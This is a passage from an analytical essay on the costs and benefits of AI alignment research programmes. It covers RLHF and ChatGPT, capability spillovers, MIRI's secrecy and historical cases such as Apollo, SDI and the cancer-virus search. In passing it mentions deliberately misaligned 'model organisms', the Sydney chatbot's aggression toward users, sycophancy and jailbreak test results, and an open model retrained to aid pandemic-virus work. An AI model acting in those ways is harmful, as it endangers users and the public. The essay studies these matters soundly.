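The value of both programmes also depends on whether their alumni take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled. If six of the moonshot's 10 alumni did, the field gained four people, at $1.5 million each. MATS has about 18 applicants for every place, so the field does not seem short of people who want to start. It may be much shorter of people who can supervise them, and a programme that turns a junior researcher into a good mentor could be worth far more than these averages suggest.

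The programme also deserves credit for bringing people into the field sooner. If the 20 people who would have entered anyway did so six months earlier, that adds 10 years of research. If the 10 additional people each work for five years, they add another 50, for a total of 60.

### Does theory prepare people for other work?

Skills learned in a theoretical programme may not transfer to work on current AI models. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus said they would probably have spent more time learning to code without the fellowship. Another, a former machine learning engineer, thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in that job. These are only two comments, but researchers who spend a year on proofs about ideal reasoners do have less time to practise training models.

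Some theorists have nevertheless gone on to lead practical research. Evan Hubinger worked on alignment theory at MIRI and now leads a team at Anthropic. In the MATS survey, an alumnus about to join that team described its subject as "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. In 2012 David Dalrymple dropped his attempt to record the worm's nervous system, and he later designed Safeguarded AI. These careers show that people can make the move, but not how often it happens or whether the earlier programmes taught the two men anything they would not have learned elsewhere.

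People may also stay loyal to an approach after it has failed. The Resolution team could be an example, but a group that kept working on a hard problem for good reasons would look the same. Gillen argues that people must fundamentally change how they understand minds before anyone can build superintelligence safely. If that is right, the researchers should carry on. It would be more worrying if they taught newcomers to ignore evidence against the approach. AFFINE told its participants that they were there for ambitious theory and "not for anything empirical". It did this to protect slow thinking from pressure to publish, but it also means that participants spend the month without the kind of test that might change their minds.

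Talented people might also have done better work elsewhere. Demski's lost months are the clearest example. One MATS alumnus said they would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and were unsure whether the change was for the better.

Defenders reply, plausibly, that ambitious goals attract people whom ordinary projects do not, and some of AFFINE's participants said they had never found anything like it. But an ambitious goal does not guarantee unusual recruits. Refine set out to find unusual thinkers and mostly failed, because it advertised on the usual websites and drew a fairly uniform crowd. The organiser concluded that he would have needed to look much harder for, say, a linguist or a sociologist.

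### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now do a growing share of research, which changes the value of trained researchers. AFFINE argues that AI is improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and technical mathematics. It expects progress on alignment to depend increasingly on people who can work out which questions to ask. It also points out that people find it very hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves.

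Automated alignment research and machine-checked proofs give this some support, since both still rely on people to set the problem or interpret the result.

AFFINE has an interest in the conclusion because it tries to teach people to find the right questions. Its evidence of success is participants' own ratings a month after the seminar, such as 8.6 out of 10 for the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. It admits that it can't measure its main goal, which was to get people thinking freely without worrying about output.

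The worked example shows how much could depend on this skill. If AI takes over most routine research after two years, the 10 additional researchers provide 20 years of work instead of 50. The 20 people who entered six months early still add 10 years, so faster entry accounts for a third of the total benefit instead of a sixth. But suppose two of the 10 can set good questions for AI systems and catch their mistakes, and each gets five times as much done as before in the remaining three years. Those two would add 30 years' worth of work, bringing the total for the 10 back to 50. More than half of that total would come from two people, and a survey that counts everyone employed in AI safety would not identify them.

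## Capability advances as harmful byproducts

Some of the people a moonshot trains go on to make AI systems more powerful, and its methods, tools and theories can have the same effect. The worked example used a guess of half a unit for this harm, which hardly affected the result. Even in the best-known case, a training method behind ChatGPT, informed people disagree about whether the harm was trivial or serious.

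### How safety research speeds up AI

Most directly, a model that does what its users want is easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for a larger one. Research into why models work can also improve capabilities, because an engineer who learns why a network makes a mistake may be able to build one that doesn't. Alignment researchers look for reliable ways to tell good answers from bad ones, and companies can use any of these to train models. Concern about AI risk also draws talented people into AI companies, where some help build the systems that worried them.

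An alignment programme can make models more capable without making anyone safer. Suppose it needs ten results before it can guarantee that a system is safe, and five of them would also make models more capable. If it stops after eight, it can't guarantee safety, but companies have at least three of the results that improve capabilities. The expected-value formula reflects this by multiplying the value of success by its small probability and subtracting the harm in full.

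### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was meant to be the first step toward more ambitious work. Paul Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he expected the simple version to run into trouble once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions. He was more interested in possible fixes, such as having AI systems help people judge. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical because human judgments were expensive, so he set out to show that it worked.

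The first project succeeded, although an early attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished a working version in 2019. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and other colleagues deployed it. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. The company released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million users by January.

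The fixes took longer. Christiano had expected them to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. So the commercially valuable step was ready years before the steps meant to make powerful AI safe.

### How much did it speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

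The commenters had two pieces of evidence, both inconclusive. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate its own highest-rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested only a modest improvement. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model's training data between the two. In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was aggressive toward users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. However, his claim that Sydney lacked RLHF rested on an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

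One participant suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones. This fits both pieces of evidence, and it would explain how a modest technical gain could matter commercially, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

The two men disagreed less about the size of the effect. Using a very broad definition, Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AI as capable as humans would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was going to companies trying to build such AI directly. Christiano estimated the effect of all his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on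 language models as well as RLHF, at a few days. He called that a wild guess, and none of the other figures is much better supported.

### Additionality, timing and learning

Christiano's defence makes several separate claims. One is that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that a team at OpenAI under John Schulman would probably have built something equally good for ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people.

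A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

He was right that the dilemma is false, but inevitability is a weaker defence than it seems because it reduces the benefit along with the harm. Suppose RLHF did 4 units of good and 6 of harm, and 10% of each would not have happened without the work. The net effect shrinks from −2 to −0.2 but is still negative. Here inevitability could make the net effect positive only if a smaller share of the harm than of the good depended on the work. Christiano made a claim of this kind, saying that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have developed it by the time it did. In that case the early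 work taught lessons and did little harm. But the argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models as small as GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and done other things in the meantime.

Christiano also thought that losing a week of preparation for dangerous AI mattered less in 2018 than it would later, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk. Whether he is right depends on what makes safety research grow. If people take up safety work in response to impressive AI systems, an earlier ChatGPT brings that work forward too, and the world loses only a week of safety work at its 2018 level. If safety research grows at its own pace, as students graduate and governments pass laws, the world loses a week just before dangerous AI arrives, when Christiano expects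 most of the effective safety work to happen.

He also argued that holding back useful methods would cause trouble later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. A commenter objected that it would be better still if people then agreed not to rush. That is true, but a researcher choosing a project in 2017 couldn't count on that much cooperation.

The last claim is that researchers learned from the work. Christiano thinks they learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and several more advanced proposals use the same components as RLHF. He conceded that if the whole approach can't work for very capable systems, most of these benefits aren't real. A comment on the post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done* makes the point that critics often judge RLHF by their own picture of AI risk. Someone who expects AI to become deceptive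 and dangerous very suddenly will think that lessons from today's chatbots are worth little, no matter when they expect that to happen.

### Safety that companies want to buy

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen extended the criticism to alignment research in general. Companies need their products to behave acceptably, so they pay for alignment, and the results help them sell more powerful systems. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". He thinks the greatest danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever controls it, for example to design a virus, and that controlling the AI doesn't remove that danger. Others can copy alignment techniques for their own purposes or strip them out. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic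 virus.

If Nielsen is right, a funder should lower the value of success in the formula as well as raise the estimate of harm, because a complete solution to alignment would leave much of the danger in place. His argument about the market also implies, though he doesn't say so, that if companies will pay for this kind of safety anyway, an outside programme that supplies some of it adds little safety and little harm. The criticism is therefore strongest against the most original work, which companies would not have produced themselves.

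Nielsen admits he doesn't know what to do instead, but he suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. A funder could usefully ask the same question about each expected byproduct.

### Interpretability

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short LessWrong post, begins with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The author's friend had pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author suggests that interpretability may have come to dominate alignment research for a similar reason, since even a partial view inside a neural network could help companies get more out of their models.

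The post is right that partial understanding could be enough for an engineer, while a safety guarantee might need full understanding. But it supports its argument with an analogy and a suspicion about motives, and gives no example of this happening. The record is mixed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that some findings have improved model designs. But sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in most practical tests, so engineers have little reason to use them, and they can't speed up engineers' work much.

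Dario Amodei takes the opposite view of the same research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes AI progress as "inexorable" but thinks people can change the order in which things are built. If so, developing interpretability sooner could do a lot of good, and the harm would be limited because powerful AI is coming anyway. But inexorable progress can still come sooner or later, and the argument over RLHF was about that timing. Amodei also runs a company that profits from better models.

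### Proofs as a training signal

ARIA deliberately offers its byproduct to AI companies. Dalrymple told ARIA that these companies are eager for new and difficult training tasks, and he expects them to use ARIA's proof checker as a training signal because it is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

In this case the capability advance is part of the plan. It might be worth the risk, since better proof-writing makes verified software cheaper. The risk is that a model trained to reason rigorously about code will also get better at research in general, including research on more powerful AI.

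ARIA probably adds little to that danger, because companies don't need its tools to get this signal. The proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 were in Lean, which existed long before ARIA's programme. ARIA would add more to the danger if companies trained on its planned languages for physical systems, which are also the part of its toolkit that probably contributes most to safety.

### Emulation and brain-inspired AI

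In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar problem with whole-brain emulation. Before scientists can copy a whole brain, they may learn enough about how brains work to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. Such an AI would not inherit a human's values, and its makers might not understand it well enough to give it any. Bostrom thought it could be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. A funder who backed emulation as the safe route might therefore get the most dangerous of the three first.

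Six years earlier, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's roadmap had listed better AI among the benefits of partial progress. Once the question became how to make advanced AI safe, the same spillover counted as a harm. The spillover is plausible, since IARPA funded a map of mouse cortex in the hope of improving machine learning.

The leading AI systems so far have come from training very large networks on text and other data, and brain maps played no obvious part. With emulation decades away and AI advancing quickly, neuroscience is less likely to lead to advanced AI first. The risk that brain mapping speeds up AI would return if progress with current methods stalled and researchers went looking for new ideas. It would then matter which circuits a programme had mapped, because findings about how brains learn so much from so little data would probably help capabilities more than findings about how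 they form motives.

### Measuring safety and capability together

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety looked for a way to tell the two kinds of progress apart without relying on argument. They collected the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and used a standard statistical method to reduce these to one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on common safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

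| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| TAP | Resists automated jailbreaks | −43% |
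| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measured general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so greater capability did not generally make models safer.

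The most relevant result for the Superalignment programme concerns scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. Researchers in this area often use QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA scores had a 78% correlation with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods developed on such tests are general capability research under another name.

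The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. They show that larger models score better on these tests, not that work on the tests made any model more powerful. They are better evidence about whether the gains would have happened anyway, because if a score rises with every larger model, a programme that raised it early only achieved sooner what the next model would have. The study also left out interpretability, which had no established tests. It is now two years old, with Llama 3 and Mixtral among its strongest models, and the correlations may have changed since. The study said this could happen and recommended that developers keep measuring them.

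Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench despite having no chat training. In the argument over RLHF, this supports Christiano's view that the strength of the underlying model matters more than the training that follows. But MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers, so it can't show whether RLHF prevented disastrous ones.

### Keeping research secret

A programme can also try to prevent the harm by not publishing. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group in the field to no longer publish all its findings openly.

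MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how AI systems pursue goals. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares wrote that he could not tell in advance whether the results would help capabilities. They might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. It makes calculations more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so results like that would be safe to publish. Or they might be like probability theory, which doesn't recognise pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the methods that do.

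Soares also had a more practical reason for the policy. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where nothing would be shared outside the group. He expected the policy to speed up the research significantly overall.

He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and show donors that its work deserved support. Other researchers would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas, though this worried him less because he thought early results were of little use to anyone else. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships.

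Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected on the secret research, and MIRI scaled it back. Secrecy may have slowed the work, or the ideas may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't learn much from the failure. They also can't check whether secrecy kept a dangerous idea from spreading. Most of MIRI's other research in those years was also private by default, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed it partly because it would produce data about the consequences of such a step, but the policy has produced very little.

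In the worked example, suppose complete secrecy removes the 0.5 units of harm but also the 1.47 units of additional byproducts. The programme's value then falls from 2.97 to 2. To make up for this, secrecy would have to raise the chance of success from 2% to about 3%. Soares did expect secrecy to speed up progress, but this would be a large improvement.

A funder would do better to decide case by case whether to publish, because a concept like corrigibility carries much less risk than a new training method. MIRI's policy allowed this, since MIRI could release individual results or share them with trusted groups. However, this takes time and good judgment about where an idea might lead, and Soares doubted that anyone could predict that well.

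MIRI also acknowledged that if ordinary deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities, so secrecy would matter less. Other researchers would also have less time to build on anything MIRI published. Secrecy is therefore most useful when there is plenty of time, which is also when publishing would help other researchers most.

### When the harm outweighs everything else

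Before subtracting harm, the moonshot in the worked example is worth 3.47 units, 2 from the chance of success and 1.47 from byproducts. Harm above 3.47 units, about seven times the original guess, would make the programme worse than doing nothing. Once failure is certain, only the 1.5 units of byproducts remain, so harm of more than 1.5 units would make it worse than doing nothing.

A funder can make these numbers easier to judge by expressing the harm as time. If each week by which a programme hastens powerful AI does 0.5 units of harm, the estimate turns negative at about seven weeks. Christiano's few days would do less than half a unit of harm. Habryka blamed ChatGPT for 8 to 16 weeks and RLHF for at least half of that, so 4 to 8 weeks or more, which could make the estimate negative. If each week does only 0.1 units of harm, the estimate turns negative at about 35 weeks, more than either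 man suggested. The result depends as much on the harm per week as on the number of weeks, but the two men argued mostly about the number of weeks.

Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for the moonshot. If success is worth ten times as much because human survival depends on it, a lost week does ten times as much harm. Suppose that at the original stakes success contributes 2 units, the byproducts contribute 1.47, and the harm takes away 3. The moonshot comes out ahead by 0.47, but only because of its byproducts. At ten times the stakes, success contributes 20 units and the harm takes away 30. If the byproducts are still worth 1.47, because they are mostly useful for things other than survival, the total is about −8.5.

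## What Apollo, Star Wars and the cancer-virus search returned

It is too early to know what the alignment programmes' byproducts will be worth in twenty years, but three American programmes of the last century are old enough to check. Apollo put people on the Moon, so it can show how large a huge programme's spillovers are but not what a failure leaves behind. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, never built its shield against nuclear missiles. A federal search for human cancer viruses ended in 1980 without the vaccine its backers wanted, shortly before research of the same kind helped scientists find the cause of AIDS.

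### The 23-to-1 return

In the 1970s NASA paid a forecasting firm, Chase Econometric Associates, to estimate what the agency's research did for the American economy. In *The economic impact of NASA R and D spending*, Evans (1976) first used a model of how industries buy from one another to estimate the short-run effects of different NASA budgets. Evans next estimated how much NASA's research, alongside other causes, had added to productivity growth across the economy. Evans then put that relationship into the firm's computer model of the economy and projected the effects of a sustained increase in NASA's research spending.

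The study estimated that a sustained $1 billion increase in NASA spending would raise the country's annual output by $23 billion by 1984. Better technology and higher productivity accounted for $21 billion, and ordinary government stimulus for the rest. So about nine-tenths of the result depends on the estimated link between NASA's research and national productivity. That link is very hard to measure, because there is only one American economy and its productivity also depends on education, investment, energy prices and research outside NASA. If NASA's budget was large in years when productivity was growing fast for other reasons, the estimate would include growth that NASA didn't cause.

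People who turned the result into "$23 for every dollar" also misread it. A sustained increase means an extra billion every year, so by 1984 NASA would have spent several billion more in total. The economy would also have gained in the years before 1984, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 23.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which checked federal spending for Congress, reviewed the study the following year. *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) called it useful exploratory work that did not convincingly prove such large benefits. GAO also raised an objection that would hold even if the $23 billion were correct. In a passage that the space-policy analyst John Pike later quoted, it said the results were "not crucial" to setting NASA's budget, because defence procurement, energy research or a tax cut could have had similar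 effects.

### Ten cents on the dollar

Pike, of the Federation of American Scientists, was a persistent critic of claims about spinoffs, the commercial products that come out of government research. His *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (1995) traced the rates of return that NASA's supporters liked to cite. The figure of $7 for every dollar had appeared in an astronomy magazine in 1991, and the $23 figure came from the Chase study. Supporters said studies had concluded that NASA's research paid better than average, but according to Pike, the studies had only assumed that it paid as well as other research.

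He thought this assumption had no basis. Companies earn about 20% on their research because they drop projects that promise less, but the government seldom chooses NASA's projects for their expected profit. His criticism doesn't quite fit the Chase study, which did try to measure the relationship. But the study couldn't separate NASA's effect from everything else that was happening, so its result was not much better than an assumption.

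Pike preferred a 1989 study by the Chapman Research Group for NASA. It covered technologies featured in NASA's annual *Spinoff* report from 1978 to 1986 and counted more than $21 billion in sales and savings. Only about $5 billion of that came from products or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology. NASA's contribution to the other $16 billion, which included over $10 billion in commercial aircraft sales, ranged from small to large. NASA's total budget in those years was about $55 billion, so Pike put the return at ten cents on the dollar.

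That figure is too harsh in some ways. It compares the spinoffs with NASA's whole budget, although most of the money paid for missions that had a value of their own, and it gives NASA no credit for the $16 billion. If NASA deserved credit for a quarter of it, the return would be about 16 cents. The figure is too generous in another way, because it treats sales as benefits. A firm that sells medical instruments uses staff and materials that could have made something else. On any of these readings, the return on the whole budget is far below seven to one.

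Pike judged NASA's aeronautics research more favorably. It cost about $2.5 billion, and he credited it with the $10 billion in aircraft sales. He was less strict here, counting these sales even though NASA's share in them was uncertain. Still, he plausibly explained the return by noting that the researchers were trying to improve commercial aircraft rather than hoping for improvements as a byproduct.

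### A test built on Soviet plans

None of these figures accounts for what would have happened without the space race. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tried to make that comparison. The difficulty was that NASA was in a hurry and gave contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant work. Those firms might have grown quickly anyway.

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to separate the effect of NASA's money from growth that would have happened anyway. The CIA wrote the assessments after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Kantor and Whalley used the declassified versions to list the technologies that space flight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for work on them. They counted an industry in a particular county as ready for the space race if it had such patents,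 and compared the growth of these local industries with that of others from 1947 to 1992. Soviet engineers did not choose their technologies based on the business prospects of American industries, such as instrument makers in Los Angeles. So if the industries that were ready grew faster only after the race began, NASA's money is the likely cause.

Apollo was well funded. The working paper *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4% of all federal spending. At the peak, NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people.

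According to the two economists' interview for the American Economic Association, *Technological spillovers* (2025), the industries that received the contracts grew roughly 35 to 50% more than the others. But they found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more without becoming noticeably more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s, so the benefits were not simply slow to arrive.

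Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The working paper had put the figure at $1.60 and called the effects "meaningful", while the published article calls them "only modest". The estimate changed fivefold between versions, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact number. More importantly, both versions found that space research did no more for growth than other government purchases. The working paper compared its $1.60 with other estimates of up to $2 for ordinary spending.

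The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties. It leaves out NASA's research centres, universities, service industries and other countries, and the 2023 paper describes its estimate of technological spillovers as a lower bound. Leaving out universities probably matters little, since they accounted for 1.7% of the people working on NASA projects in 1965. Leaving out software and satellite services could matter more.

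Other research has found much higher returns on public science. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, cites an estimate by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that federal research outside defence returns 140 to 210%. That is an average over many agencies, so it is compatible with a low return on Apollo. The study of medical research grants described earlier also found large spillovers into other fields. Kantor's explanation is that basic science produces ideas others can use, whereas Apollo's engineers mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development.

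If this explanation is right, agent foundations should have wider spillovers than a programme to build a particular gatekeeper, although so far logical induction, one of its main results, has spread only among theorists. Whalley advised judging such missions by how much people value completing them. That is easy to accept for Apollo, which succeeded, but it removes most of the argument for a programme with a 2% chance of success, unless success is worth an enormous amount.

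### Trillions from a missile shield

President Reagan launched SDI in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Within a few years, its backers were claiming spinoffs. The Los Angeles Times article *Prospects of ‘Star Wars’ Spinoffs Stir Hope, Doubt* reports that they expected technology of "untold value" for conventional weapons even if the missile shield never worked. Four days before the 1986 elections, Reagan told an audience in Colorado that SDI could create jobs and industries as the space programme had. Enthusiasts also expected better car tail lights and lasers that would desalinate seawater.

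The market research firm Business Communications Company made the largest forecast, predicting between $5 trillion and $20 trillion in private sales of SDI spinoffs. The lower figure was about the size of the American economy at the time. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *SDI's Trillion Dollar Dividend* (1988) repeated the forecast and called it realistic if the space programme was a precedent. It also gave NASA's valuation of Apollo's spinoffs, about $600–700 million a year. At that rate, sales of SDI spinoffs would have taken more than 7,000 years to reach $5 trillion.

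Heritage argued that SDI deserved support as a defence against Soviet missiles, whatever else it produced. It also urged the administration to use the "spinoff argument" more vigorously, especially against complaints about the cost.

Critics raised questions that a funder should ask about any byproduct. The economist Lester Thurow pointed out that equipment for space must be extremely light, small and reliable, and that these qualities are worth much less on the ground. He also thought that in recent decades inventions had mostly moved from civilian industry to the military, as the transistor had. Pike asked how much of the work others were already doing, and said he could list many examples. The Army, the Pentagon's research agency and several universities were already working on rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force, and the Navy was working on lasers. Others said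 that SDI would draw scarce optics specialists away from civilian research. Supporters could answer that SDI was drawing new people into optics. The University of Alabama in Huntsville started a programme at about the same time as SDI, and it soon had 12 undergraduates and 40 graduate students. But the university acted on the advice of government and aerospace experts, and the timing alone doesn't show that SDI was the reason.

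In 1988 the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group, published a year-long study of SDI's potential civilian spinoffs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Advances From ‘Star Wars’ Unlikely, Study Finds*, the council concluded that hopes for civilian technology were largely illusory, and that any commercial spinoffs were unlikely to be substantial compared with the cost. The council had criticised SDI in almost all its earlier work, so its conclusion was no surprise. The Pentagon called the study "fundamentally flawed" and said it had never justified the research by promising large commercial benefits, although the president had come close to doing so in Colorado.

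### The agency's own list

SDI set up an office to find commercial uses for its research, with a free database of nearly 2,000 technologies. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Technology Applications Report* (1992) describes more than 50 of them, some already in use. AccSys Technology had adapted a particle accelerator developed for an anti-missile beam and built it into a cancer treatment centre in California. Physical Optics Corporation was selling a filter for scientific instruments, and a maker of hip implants had licensed a material developed to insulate rockets.

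Many other entries describe what a technology "could" do. One accelerator could sterilise medical products, treat contaminated water, preserve food and weld submarine hulls. Very bright light-emitting diodes could let drivers notice brake lights a fifth of a second sooner. Car lights were on the enthusiasts' list in 1987 and were still only a possibility five years later. LED brake lights are now common, but manufacturers had good reason to develop them without a missile shield, so SDI can't be credited with much of their value.

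The organisation also reported that small firms that had won its contracts in at least two years were growing by 48% on average. It said government money alone couldn't explain the growth. But a firm that wins a second contract has usually done well with the first, and may have been growing already. A comparison with firms that narrowly missed winning contracts, like the one for Energy Department grants, would have been better evidence.

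By 1992 a few firms had turned SDI research into products, according to the agency that funded them. Nobody seems to have checked later what those products earned or whether the firms would have developed them anyway. Judging by anything on the list, the forecast of trillions was far too high. The critics' claim that the spinoffs would be small compared with the cost looks right, though the evidence is mostly that nobody has ever produced a large figure backed by an actual product.

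### A rocket to a planet nobody had found

The cancer-virus search began with animals. Peyton Rous showed around 1910 that something smaller than a bacterium could pass a tumour from one chicken to another, and in the 1950s Ludwik Gross did the same with leukaemia in mice. The success of the polio vaccine then persuaded many people that enough money could solve such problems. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute started a programme to find a human leukaemia virus and make a vaccine, and later widened it to other cancers as the Special Virus Cancer Program. According to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*, the programme spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project cost.

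The MIT historian Robin Scheffler spent a long time looking for the discovery that had justified spending so much money on the cancer-virus search and found none. For every advocate of the theory that viruses cause human cancer, there were several prominent sceptics. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, he compared the programme to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Its managers borrowed methods from NASA and the Pentagon, and relied heavily on contracts that specified the work scientists would do. They began preparing to mass-produce a vaccine before anyone had found a virus, arguing that cancer was killing people too quickly to wait for agreement.

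By the time the programme ended in 1980, most doctors believed that viruses caused few human cancers. They were partly wrong, since scientists now attribute between a tenth and a sixth of cancers to viruses, including most cervical cancer and much liver cancer. Scheffler describes a 1978 meeting at which two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore and Baruch Blumberg, argued about a vaccine against hepatitis B, which researchers suspected of causing liver cancer. Baltimore objected that even preventing every case in Africa would not fulfil their mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The vaccine later became one of the most valuable tools for preventing cancer. So a mission can also make its leaders overlook a partial success.

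The programme's clearest scientific result, which its planners had not been looking for, was the discovery of oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer when they mutate or become active at the wrong time. It came from research on tumour viruses in animals. MIT News calls it a direct result of the programme's funding, and Scheffler thinks the link between these viruses and the genetics of cancer would otherwise have taken "quite a while" longer to find.

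### From tumour viruses to HIV

Many of the animal tumour viruses were retroviruses, which store their genes as RNA and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. HIV is also a retrovirus. Researchers were able to identify it quickly because they knew these viruses, had a test for detecting them, could grow the right human cells, and had a reason to suspect a retrovirus.

Scheffler says that once there was a polio vaccine, a lot of polio virologists needed other work, and some turned to tumour viruses. The cancer programme then gave many researchers a reason to stay in the field. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of one group, describes how its members surveyed cancer patients for a different kind of virus and found nothing. They had answered the specific question they were funded to study, so they moved on to retroviruses.

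The test depended on reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies a retrovirus's RNA into DNA. Howard Temin proposed in 1964 that these viruses insert a DNA copy of themselves into the cell. Most biologists rejected the idea because they thought genetic information could not flow from RNA to DNA. In 1970 he and Baltimore separately found the enzyme that makes the copy. Robert Gallo, at the National Cancer Institute, then worked out how to use the enzyme to detect infection. A researcher adds DNA building blocks and a suitable strand of RNA to fluid from a cell culture. If the fluid makes DNA from the RNA, it probably contains a retrovirus, provided the researcher can rule out the cells' own enzymes. Gallo (2005), in *The discovery of the first human retrovirus*, describes this as one of his two main approaches.

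The other was to find substances that would keep human blood cells growing in a dish. In 1976 his group discovered one, now called interleukin-2, which lets T cells, a kind of immune cell, survive long enough for a virus inside them to multiply. Using both methods, the group found the first human retrovirus, HTLV-I, which causes a rare cancer of T cells, and reported it in 1980. According to *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*, the *Journal of Virology* had immediately rejected the discovery, with comments that amounted to saying everyone knew there were no human retroviruses.

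Research on cats gave scientists a reason to suspect that a retrovirus caused AIDS. In 1973 William Hardy and colleagues showed that cats could catch a leukaemia virus from one another. The same virus also destroyed the cats' immune systems, which killed more of them than cancer did. When young men in American cities began dying of failed immune systems in 1981, Don Francis, a government disease investigator who had studied the cat virus for his doctorate, phoned his old supervisor, Max Essex. "This is feline leukemia in people," he reportedly said. By 1982 Gallo and Essex were proposing a retrovirus as the cause, when scientists had at least a dozen other theories.

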